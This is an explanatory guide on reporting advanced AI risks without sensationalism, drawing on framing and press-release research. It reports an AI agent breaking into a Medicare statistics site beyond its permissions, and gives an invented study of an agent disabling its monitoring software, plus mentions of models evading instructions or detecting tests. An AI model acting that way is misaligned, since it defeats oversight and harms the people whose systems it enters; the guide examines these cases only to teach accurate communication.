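# Communicating the risks of advanced AI without sensationalism: evidence, methods and training

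## What risk communication is and what makes a framing sensational

Risk communication is the exchange of information about possible harms so that people can judge them and decide what to do. Public agencies, companies, doctors and journalists have practised it for decades, on subjects such as chemical plants, nuclear energy and surgery. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject, and a more awkward one because some of its harms are already common while others have never happened but would be catastrophic. People who explain these dangers can easily frighten, reassure or excite an audience more than the evidence warrants.

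### The risks in question

In everyday speech a risk is a danger, but specialists use the word more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped shape, defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Multiplying the two gives an average toll, but people may not see risks with the same average toll as equal. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 lives has the same average toll as the certain loss of ten (0.01 × 1,000 = 10), yet plenty of people would call the first the greater risk. Fischhoff (1995) recalled in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* that experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology killed in an average year and still disagree about how risky it was, perhaps because laypeople gave more weight to the chance of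 a catastrophe. How much weight a catastrophe deserves is a question of values that measurement cannot settle.

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write, program, analyse images and answer scientific questions. Many also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. The term excludes software that does a single job, such as ranking search results or playing chess. News stories often call both kinds "AI", so readers may mistake a fault in one for a danger in the other.

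Immediate harms are those AI already causes or is about to cause, such as fraud, bias, job loss or damage to vulnerable users. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people, and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found that harm from AI-generated scams and images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Communicators can therefore exaggerate this harm even though nobody disputes that it occurs.

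Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. One route that researchers study is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. There are no victims to count, so the evidence comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Bengio and colleagues, using research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas. That judgement is now a year old, and communicators mislead people if they present it as a description of today's systems.

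### From handing down numbers to asking people

Fischhoff, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the history of risk communication as a series of stages. At each stage, practitioners believed they needed only one more step.

Engineers and analysts at first assumed that they only had to get the numbers right. They worked hard and kept quiet, which was often enough. But when a risk became a public issue, their earlier silence looked like concealment. So they released the numbers, largely as they had produced them, and learned that few people could use them. Some readers suspected that the analysts were being obscure on purpose. The numbers also depended on choices that the analysts had not disclosed. For example, counting lost years of life instead of premature deaths can change how hazards rank, because it gives more weight to the deaths of young people.

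The next step was to explain the numbers, which meant choosing which ones to explain. Fischhoff described work by Jon Merz, who modelled the decision facing patients considering surgery on an artery in the neck. Only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference to the choice. Fischhoff concluded that doctors should hide nothing, but that their first duty is to make sure patients understand those few. He added that people sometimes have little interest in the estimates and want to know how the dangerous process works.

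Two further attempts relied on persuasion. In the first, communicators compared a new risk with one that people already ran, implying that anyone who accepted the old risk should accept the new one. These comparisons were unpopular for good reason, since people accept large risks that bring large benefits and refuse small ones that bring none. A well-known guide for plant managers included a table of comparative risks, but warned repeatedly, in capital letters, that using it for comparisons could badly damage the user's credibility. In the second attempt, communicators also described the benefits, to show that the risk was worth taking. This was an improvement, but it showed how much depends on wording, since the same change can be described as a doubling of the risk or as a rise from 0.000001 to 0.000002.

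Practitioners then focused on treating the public politely, and later on working with them as partners. Respect matters because people who feel slighted often suspect that someone is about to overrule them. But courtesy alone leaves the public with nothing to do except object. As partners, laypeople contribute knowledge that experts lack, such as whether their neighbours would follow an official evacuation plan. The last entry in Fischhoff's list is "all of the above", because each stage builds on the earlier ones without replacing them. He expected some disagreement to remain, and thought the best outcome was "fewer, but better conflicts", in which people argue about real issues instead of misunderstandings.

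Fischhoff called this history speculative and noted that nobody had systematically documented the field's past, but its direction matches the official thinking of the period. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the US National Academy of Sciences, which defined risk communication as "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion". The review also uses the sociologist Ortwin Renn's division of risk debates into three levels, which concern technical facts, whether an institution deserves trust, and values and worldviews. Better information helps with disagreements about facts, but it does much less for someone who doubts an AI company's motives or objects to building machines that outperform people. The research on dialogue should be applied with caution, because most of it concerns government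 regulators, who have powers and duties that a campaigner or a video maker does not.

### Frames

Every communicator has to leave most things out. Entman (1993) gave the standard account of this process in *Framing*, where he wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", with salient meaning noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was American reporting of foreign affairs during the Cold War, in which a civil war was the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the moral charge and US support for the other side the remedy. A single sentence about AI can also contain all four elements: "Reckless companies are racing to build machines they cannot control, and only a halt will stop them." Omissions matter as much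 as inclusions, because few readers will supply a missing cause or remedy themselves.

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of framing. One, equivalency framing, puts the same fact in different words, such as 5% unemployment or 95% employment. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each option saves 200 people on average, and 72% chose the certain one. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die.

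Emphasis framing selects different facts, so each version gives readers different information, though all of it may be true. Druckman cites research in which people tended to support government spending on the poor when they read that it would help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they read that it would raise taxes.

The distinction between equivalence and emphasis framing matters in practice to anyone writing about AI. "The model refused 95% of dangerous requests" and "the model complied with 5% of dangerous requests" are equivalent if those are the only two outcomes. But a speaker who picks one of two logically equal wordings also hints at what they think, as Brugman (2025) explains in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. A careful writer can address this by printing both. Emphasis framing has no such simple remedy. An article on AI in hospitals might dwell on faster diagnosis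 or on mistaken diagnosis, and neither can be calculated from the other, so the writer has to judge whether the selection leaves a fair impression of the evidence.

A frame does not determine what people think. Entman pointed out that people with firm views may reject a frame they are offered. Druckman, after reviewing the research, concluded that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

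### A test for sensational framing

All communication involves framing, so framing is not a fault in itself. A framing is sensational when its wording, omissions or imagery provoke a stronger reaction than the evidence warrants. Five questions help identify sensational framing.

1. Likelihood: does the account turn something possible into something probable, or something probable into something inevitable?
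2. Severity: does it make the harm, or the benefit, larger or more widespread than the evidence shows?
3. Closeness in time: does it bring a distant or undated event near?
4. Certainty: does it present a disputed or thinly supported finding as settled?
5. Intentions: does it credit an AI system with wishes, hatred or plans that nobody has shown it to have?

Likelihood and certainty are easy to confuse. "A 10% chance" describes likelihood, while certainty depends on whether the 10% comes from long records or from one person's hunch. A writer can report the figure correctly and still hide how weak its basis is.

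The questions apply to any prediction, so an advertisement can fail them as badly as a horror story. The sensational sentences in the table below are made up. The measured ones are based on findings by Bengio and colleagues, except the one on extinction, which paraphrases a 2023 public statement.

| Subject | Sensational | Measured | What the sensational version overstates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI is going to wipe us out, and its makers know it. | Hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. | Likelihood, certainty |
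| Behaviour in tests | The AI knows we are watching and is biding its time. | Some models can tell a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. | Intentions, certainty |
| Jobs | AI will have emptied the offices by next summer. | In some exposed occupations, such as writing, there are signs of lower demand for early-career workers. Economists disagree about what will follow. | Closeness in time, severity |
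| Safety | Experts have tested the model, and it is perfectly safe. | The model passed its safety tests, but such tests do not reliably predict the risk in real use. | Certainty |
| Medicine | AI will cure every disease within ten years. | AI is already useful in healthcare and research, though far more in some countries than in others. | Likelihood, closeness in time, size of the benefit |

The measured sentences about extinction and testing are alarming, in that they stress a severe danger, but they stay within their evidence. The sentence about perfect safety makes an unsupported claim in a calm tone.

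Specialists have complained that stories about AI exaggerate both its benefits and its dangers, which is a reason not to treat alarm as the only form of sensationalism. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The interviewees thought that positive stories about AI were either too optimistic or close to magic, and that negative ones were either spectacles of machine takeover or threats to the individual's livelihood and safety. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies, all of which compete for attention. The study covers scholars' opinions of AI stories and did not count the stories themselves, and it predates ChatGPT.

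The test works best when someone can compare an account with its source, such as a headline with the research it reports. It is less definite when experts disagree about the size of a danger, because whether an account overstates the danger then depends on whose estimate is used.

### The 2023 statement and the news of late 2026

The best-known public warning about AI is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories called on the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, along with other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers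 wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many prominent people shared them.

Judged by the five questions, the sentence is grave but mostly restrained. It contains no probability, no date and no claim about what an AI system might want. Extinction is the most severe outcome possible, but the signatories ask only that the world give the risk priority. Whether they were right to be so worried is a separate matter. The sentence's weakness is that it is so brief that it leaves out how likely extinction is and how it might come about.

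The signatories had put extinction from AI on the same list of priorities as nuclear war without saying that the two risks were equal in size, but early descriptions of the statement suggested that they were. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, headlined its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The press release also described the coalition of signatories as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, though signatures can establish only that the signers think so. Fortune (2023), reporting the same day on more than 300 signatories, described threats to human survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". Both the press release and Fortune printed the original sentence in full, so a careful reader could spot the difference.

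Three and a half years later, the subject is in the news almost daily. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but pressure on the industry had grown after several cases in which AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company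 also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These events are serious, and a plain account of them is alarming enough. But the news site Raw Story covered the Axios report under the headline *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous to release'* (2026), with a photograph of people marching against AI extinction. The article's opening lines repeat Mills's finding accurately. Where her headline described employees who "sound alarm", Raw Story's editors wrote of "horror" and "terrified" staffers, and their photograph linked a dispute about releasing products to human extinction.

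## How a finding about AI becomes a sensational story, and how to rewrite it

Raw Story's editors made the Axios report more frightening with only a headline and a photograph. More often, a finding passes through several people who each drop a detail that seemed dispensable, and the result can be badly wrong even if nobody lied. A research paper or a company's incident report becomes a press release, a reporter turns the release into an article, an editor adds a headline, and someone makes a forty-second video from the headline.

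### What goes missing on the way

Suppose researchers test whether an AI agent will interfere with the software that monitors it. They run one model 1,000 times in a simulated office and instruct it to finish its task whatever happens. In 12 runs, the agent switches off the monitoring software. The study and all the wording below are invented.

| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
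| Paper | In 12 of 1,000 simulated runs, one model with orders to finish its task at all costs disabled a monitoring program. We did not test ordinary instructions. | Nothing |
| Press release | AI agents can disable their own safety monitoring, researchers find. | The simulation, the orders, the rate, the single model, the caveat |
| Headline | AI switches off its own safety controls | The mention of researchers, and the word "can" |
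| Short video | AI has started fighting back, and scientists can't stop it. | Everything but the subject, and the motive is new |

The press officer introduced most of the distortion here, in a sentence that many researchers would approve. Safety researchers often build extreme tests to find out whether a behaviour is possible at all. Readers who aren't told about the agent's orders will assume that it acted this way during ordinary work. They also need to know that the finding about "AI agents" comes from one model made by one company.

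The base rate is how often something happens out of all the times it could, here 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. Leaving it out makes the behaviour sound typical. But the figure should not reassure readers either, because a company might run an agent millions of times, and nobody has measured the rate under ordinary instructions.

Good news becomes sensational in the same way. "The model outscored doctors on written exam questions" turns into "AI outperforms doctors", and then "you may never need a doctor again".

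Sometimes the hype starts in the paper itself. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted promotional words in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, and it rose more slowly in papers from other fields. The count doesn't show whether the promotional words in a given paper were justified, but a press officer who copies an abstract faithfully now repeats more of them, on average, than in 2015.

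### How much of the exaggeration starts in the press release

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined where the exaggeration entered. They collected 462 press releases on health research issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 related news stories. They looked for exaggeration in advice to readers, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about people based on studies of animals or cells. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article, such as by changing "wine drinkers have higher cancer rates" to "wine raises your risk of cancer".

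*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the 2011 figure first, then the later one.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after a faithful release |
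|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40%, 51% | 58%, 49% | 17%, 60% |
| Cause and effect | 33%, 27% | 81%, 82% | 18%, 16% |
| Animals to humans | 36%, 21% | 86%, 72% | 10%, 9% |

The pattern held for cause and effect and for animal research, where news stories mostly exaggerated when the press release had done so first. The link disappeared for advice, and Bratton and colleagues suspected that their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a journalist reporting on the benefits of chocolate added a sensible reminder not to eat too much, the coders had to count the reminder as exaggerated advice.

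Sumner and colleagues also reported odds ratios, which are easy to turn into a sensational claim. For claims about cause and effect, the odds of exaggerated news were 20 times higher after an exaggerated press release. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not. News was exaggerated 81% of the time after an exaggerated release, which gives odds of about 4.3 (81 ÷ 19), and 18% of the time otherwise, which gives odds of about 0.2 (18 ÷ 82). Exaggeration in the news was therefore about four and a half times as common after an exaggerated release, and a press officer who wrote "20 times more likely" would be exaggerating the finding.

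Both studies were observational, and a result that tempts a press officer to exaggerate might tempt a reporter too, whatever the press release says. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial with nine UK press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. The offices sent in draft press releases, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of them to four groups. For one group, they suggested a headline and main claim that fitted the evidence, using "may" or "is linked to" for a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only a harmless synonym. The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then coded 2,257 news items.

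Randomly assigning press releases to be corrected had a small effect. When the researchers had set out to correct the wording, 56% of news headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52% for the other releases. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was small partly because most of the other releases were already cautious, so the groups hardly differed. Press offices also rejected many of the suggested changes, including more than half of those for headlines.

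When Adams and colleagues instead sorted the releases by the wording that journalists actually received, the gap was much wider. News headlines fitted the evidence 60% of the time after a careful release headline and 32% after a careless one. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of news items if the release contained one, and in under 1% if it did not. This comparison is not randomised, and offices that write carefully may differ in other ways. But reporters work from press releases, and they are unlikely to have added those statements independently. Careful releases therefore probably improve the news, though nobody has established by how much.

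In the trial, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had tried to fit the claims to the evidence, which may reassure press officers who worry that caution will reduce coverage. In both observational studies, exaggerated releases made the news slightly more often, but the differences could be due to chance. The main evidence that exaggeration helps is a Dutch study, cited by Bratton and colleagues, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Exaggeration may therefore increase coverage modestly, though the British studies did not detect an effect. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported that overstated causal claims became less common in British releases after the first study came out.

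### What is known about AI news

All these studies concern health. AI news may work differently, because companies announce many of the findings about their own products, often without a peer-reviewed article that reporters could check the announcement against.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, and found little hype. Most articles described current uses of AI, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Grand promises tended to take up one or two sentences and came from people in the industry. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. The choice of sources need not be the cause, because reporters who already plan a critical article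 may look for critics. The articles also date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023. They also dispute that journalists systematically hyped AI, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They criticize the newspapers for treating AI's spread as unavoidable, which served the companies selling it. That treatment also overstates how likely the spread is, though subtly.

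These are respected newspapers, and other outlets may do worse. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023 that found headlines were often sensational and only 13% were about positive uses of AI.

### Why people exaggerate

Frightening stories attract readers. A Freethink opinion piece by a critic of AI doom warnings gives some examples. A Guardian writer reported that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion piece on best-case scenarios. A Microsoft executive described the New York Times's account of a disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot as one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. The critic chose these anecdotes to support an argument, but editors can judge from their own traffic figures whether frightening stories attract more readers.

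Journalists also have better reasons for preferring bad news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Freethink that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist quoted in the same article, argues that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more attention. A reporter with three stories to file may not have an afternoon to read a paper's appendix. This lack of time also favors optimistic coverage, because company announcements come with quotations ready to use. Nielsen observed in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry sources tend to lead AI reporting, which often takes their claims at face value.

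Social media platforms are another filter, because they tend to show a post to more people when its first viewers stop and react. A post has a second or two to get those viewers' attention, and a detail like "in 12 of 1,000 simulated runs" rarely gets it.

Sumner and colleagues laid most of the blame on universities' growing competition and self-promotion, combined with the pressure on journalists to do more in less time. They pointed out that scientists help draft most university press releases and approve them before release. Researchers therefore have more power over the coverage when they review the draft press release than after the story is published.

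### An editing procedure

The following steps work on a press release, an article or a video script, and on someone else's draft as well as one's own.

1. Find the strongest claim. It is usually in the headline, the first two sentences or the opening seconds. Mark whatever would most alarm, reassure or excite a person who stopped there.
2. Trace it to its source. Go past other people's articles to the paper, the incident report or the transcript, and find the sentence that supports the claim. If there is none, cut the claim. Note who is speaking and how they could know.
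3. Restore the conditions. Put back the system, its instructions, whether the setting was real or simulated, how often the thing happened and out of how many tries. A short piece cannot hold them all, so keep those that would change a reader's conclusion.
4. Choose verbs for what the system did, and leave out motives that nobody has established.
5. Check the headline and the picture against the finished text. Someone else may have chosen both, so ask to see them before publication.

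The fourth step, which concerns human-like wording, causes the most argument. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a set of recommendations for language-technology researchers who deal with the news media, lists cognitive terminology among the three main difficulties. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) goes further, arguing that human-like wording helps create the misperceptions on which hype depends. "The model wants to survive" and "the agent decided to escape" both attribute an inner life to the system, whereas "the model copied its files to another server" describes only an event. Freethink's author would also ban "behaves", which seems too strict, since engineers discuss the behaviour of bridges without implying intent. Where there is evidence about motives, a writer can report it directly, for example that the model's written reasoning included a plan to hide a file.

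### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Within hours people had described it in dozens of ways, and there are now good records to judge those descriptions against.

The strongest claim was in the headlines. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) named the whole scheme, though only a statistics site was involved. Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) also replaced the agent with the company, as though OpenAI's staff had ordered an attack, and its summary described Medicare as the "national universal healthcare system". Readers who saw only those words could fear for their medical records. Adding one word after "Medicare" prevents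 most of the misunderstanding. The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026) added "website", and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) added "portal", though "statistics" would have been more useful than either.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is the best source for tracing the claim. Its timeline draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information. Albanese said at first that nobody believed it had accessed personal information "at this stage". Both statements describe what people had found by a certain date, and one comes from the company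 at fault. A writer should keep the attribution and not shorten the statements to "no personal data was taken".

Sources differ on the date. Albanese gave 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), while Information Age's timeline gives the early hours of 19 June. The time difference probably explains this, because it was still 18 June in the United States. Writing "in June" avoids the problem.

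Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) counts the days correctly, but a reader might infer that OpenAI knew about the incident for all 84. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. So the company knew for at least four weeks before it told the agency. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The headline of Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) is fair because it gives Albanese's opinion in his own words.

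A full account would say that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It would also say that the agent's task was to research medical spending, and that it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and dividing one breach by that total would make the event look extremely rare. But presumably most of those runs never brought an agent up against a barrier it had no permission to pass. Without a count of the runs that did, it is better not to give a rate.

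The most common loaded word was "rogue". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) used it in the headline and the picture label, and five days later it was still in the summary line of The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The agent was pursuing its assignment by means that nobody had authorised, whereas "rogue" suggests that it had abandoned its orders. What it did is arguably just as worrying but calls for a different remedy. "Infiltrated", Albanese's word in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), faintly suggests espionage. EconoTimes and Novaknown preferred forms of "accessed", which is too weak because anyone can access a public website. "Broke into" or "hacked" fits the known facts.

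Pictures deserve the same scrutiny. Information Age illustrated its sober timeline with a picture of Parliament House under a dark cloud. A screenshot of the statistics site would have been less dramatic, but it would have shown readers what the agent broke into.

In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that Albanese had called the direct effects minor and the incident itself "completely unacceptable". These judgements are consistent, because little harm may have followed, but a company's software had entered a government system without permission and the government learned of it months later. Poor accounts tend to report either the minor effects or the seriousness of the breach, but not both.

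An overstated version:

> A rogue AI has broken into Australia's health system, and its makers covered up the attack for three months. Nobody's medical records are safe.

An understated version:

> An OpenAI model accessed health statistics on a government website while doing research. It accessed no personal data, and the company notified the authorities.

A measured version:

> **OpenAI agent broke into Medicare statistics site; government learned months later**
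>
> An AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website in June and retrieved non-public data on Medicare. The agent, an internal model without the usual public safeguards, was researching medical spending. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not alert the responsible agency until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

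Nothing supports the last sentence of the overstated version, and "covered up" presents a delay as deliberate concealment. The understated version is harder to catch because most of it is true, and an editor who looks only for alarming words would approve it. It leaves out that the agent had no permission and that the company was slow, and it changes "found no evidence" to a flat denial.

For a short video, the measured version has to lose about two-thirds of its length. The safeguards and the exact dates can go. The word "statistics", the line about patient records and the delay should stay:

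> In June, an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into a Medicare statistics website. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent reached patient records. But the company didn't tell the Australian government until September.

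## Learning what an audience believes and testing a draft on it

The measured version of the Medicare story matches its sources, but readers could still misunderstand it. Someone who believes that every computer program follows instructions written line by line may conclude that an OpenAI engineer told the agent to break in. Checking the text against its sources won't reveal this kind of misunderstanding, so writers have to ask people how they understood the draft.

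In *Risk Communication* (2002), Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues describe a systematic way of asking people what they believe, called the mental models approach. They complain in the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach* that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass a draft around the office for approval. If the audience misses the point, the communicators may decide that the public is stupid or hysterical.

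### The mental models method

A mental model is a person's set of beliefs about how something works. People use these beliefs, some of which may be wrong, to interpret new information. The mental models method compares the audience's beliefs with expert knowledge and focuses on the differences that matter for a decision.

Researchers first map what experts know by reviewing the literature, consulting specialists and drawing an influence diagram. Each factor in the diagram is a point, and an arrow joins two factors if knowing one should change a prediction about the other. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give the example of age and severe COVID-19 in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). They recommend asking members of the audience about their goals and options before drawing the diagram, so that it covers the science the audience's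 decision depends on.

The next step is to hold open interviews. In *Assessing what to address in science communication*, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013) advise starting with a question that doesn't suggest an answer. In the early 1990s, their interviewers began with "tell us about climate change". People talked about the ozone hole, aerosol cans and carbon dioxide, but rarely about energy use. Many had confused the loss of ozone with global warming. Starting with a question about power stations would have suggested the link to energy use, and the interviewers would not have learned how rarely people thought of it themselves.

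Interviewers then ask people to say more about whatever they have raised, and only later turn to specific topics. They must also save any corrections of false statements for the end, which subject experts find especially hard. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to reveal the most common beliefs. Focus groups are a poor substitute because participants tend to hold back beliefs that the rest of the group does not share. After the interviews, two people independently compare each transcript with the expert map.

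Fifteen interviews show which beliefs exist but not how many people hold them, so the researchers follow up with a larger survey. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true-or-false statements to multiple-choice questions, which are more likely to give away the answer. Either format can leave participants remembering a false statement as true, so it is wise to give them the correct answers before they leave.

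The draft should fill the common gaps and correct the common mistakes in words that interviewees used. Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, is easy to deal with, but Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in which people assumed that it contaminated a home for years, like toxic waste. A leaflet that only stressed the danger might have convinced them that nothing could be done. Sometimes the experts have missed something. In Kenya, food safety specialists wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant, but did not know that shoppers avoided disinfected meat because they feared the chemical.

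The last step is to test the draft. In a think-aloud test, people from the audience say whatever comes into their minds as they read. They may stumble over a word, look for something that isn't there or dislike the tone. The writer revises the draft and tests it with someone else, while experts check that it is still accurate.

All this takes time, and few researchers have tested whether it helps. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches made in 2014, covers more than 100 papers that used the method. The researchers wrote and tested a communication in only 12 of them, and only five of those reported random assignment. All 12 found some benefit, usually in what people knew. But the researchers often wrote both the brochure and the quiz used to test it, which gave their brochure an advantage.

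One study in the review avoided that problem by comparing a video on sexually transmitted disease with a book that contained the same information. The young women in the two groups learned about the same amount, so a quiz alone would have shown little difference between them. But clinical tests found disease about twice as often among women in the comparison groups as among those who had watched the video.

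### A sketch for loss of control over AI

Suppose a campaign group wants to help voters judge a proposed law on testing advanced AI, and must explain how people could lose control of an AI system. The map below is a sketch that specialists would need to correct.

The map starts with loss of control and works backwards. Arrows lead to that outcome from five factors: what a system can do, what its training has disposed it to pursue, what it can reach (accounts, money, other computers), whether people would notice a problem, and whether they could still stop it. The factors further back are competition between companies, which may shorten testing, and the law, which voters can influence. The map should mark an arrow as disputed where specialists disagree about it.

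The interviewer might open with "Tell me about artificial intelligence" and later ask what, if anything, could go wrong. The interviewer should introduce the phrase "loss of control" only near the end, and ask what the person takes it to mean. Some people may think of a runaway robot, and others of a government that has failed to regulate an industry.

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, gives an idea of what people might say. It asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and why. About 31% disagreed. Of these, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% that AI would not cause extinction and 22% that it was not a threat yet. Another 9% thought AI would remain under human control, and 5% that it was incapable of such harm, often because it had no feelings or consciousness. The table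 matches some of these beliefs with what a draft could explain.

| Belief | Missing part of the map | What a draft could explain |
|---|---|---|
| AI does only what people program it to do. | What training disposes a system to pursue | Developers train a model and do not write out its behaviour line by line. Nobody told OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare site. |
| Someone can always switch it off. | Whether people notice in time | OpenAI documented the Medicare breach only after a retrospective review. |
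| It has no emotions, so it has no reason to harm us. | What the system is trying to do | An agent can do damage in the course of an ordinary task, whether or not it feels anything. |
| It has no body. | What the system can reach | An agent with the right access can send messages, spend money and enter other computers. |
| It is not a threat yet. | How long precautions take | The time to start depends on how long safeguards take to build, as well as on when the danger might arrive. |

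The most common objection, that other problems matter more, is largely a judgement about priorities, which a fact sheet cannot correct. The statement's wording may also have provoked it, since many people objected specifically to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities pointed out that these people might still support action on AI.

The answers are now dated, and one person dismissed the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not take dictation reliably. The list is also one-sided, because the researchers analysed only the reasons of people who disagreed with the statement. Some who agreed may have done so because they thought AI already hated humanity. A campaign based on this list would correct only the mistakes that reassure people, so its interviewers should also talk to people who are already frightened.

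### Dread and unknown risk

How threatening a danger feels depends on more than people's beliefs about how it works. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic, with Fischhoff and others, asked people to rate hazards on scales such as how voluntary exposure was and how well science understood the risk. Two dimensions, dread and unknown risk, summarised most of the ratings. A hazard scores high on dread if people fear it and see it as deadly, catastrophic and beyond their control. It scores high on unknown risk if it seems new and poorly understood, or if its harm is slow to appear.

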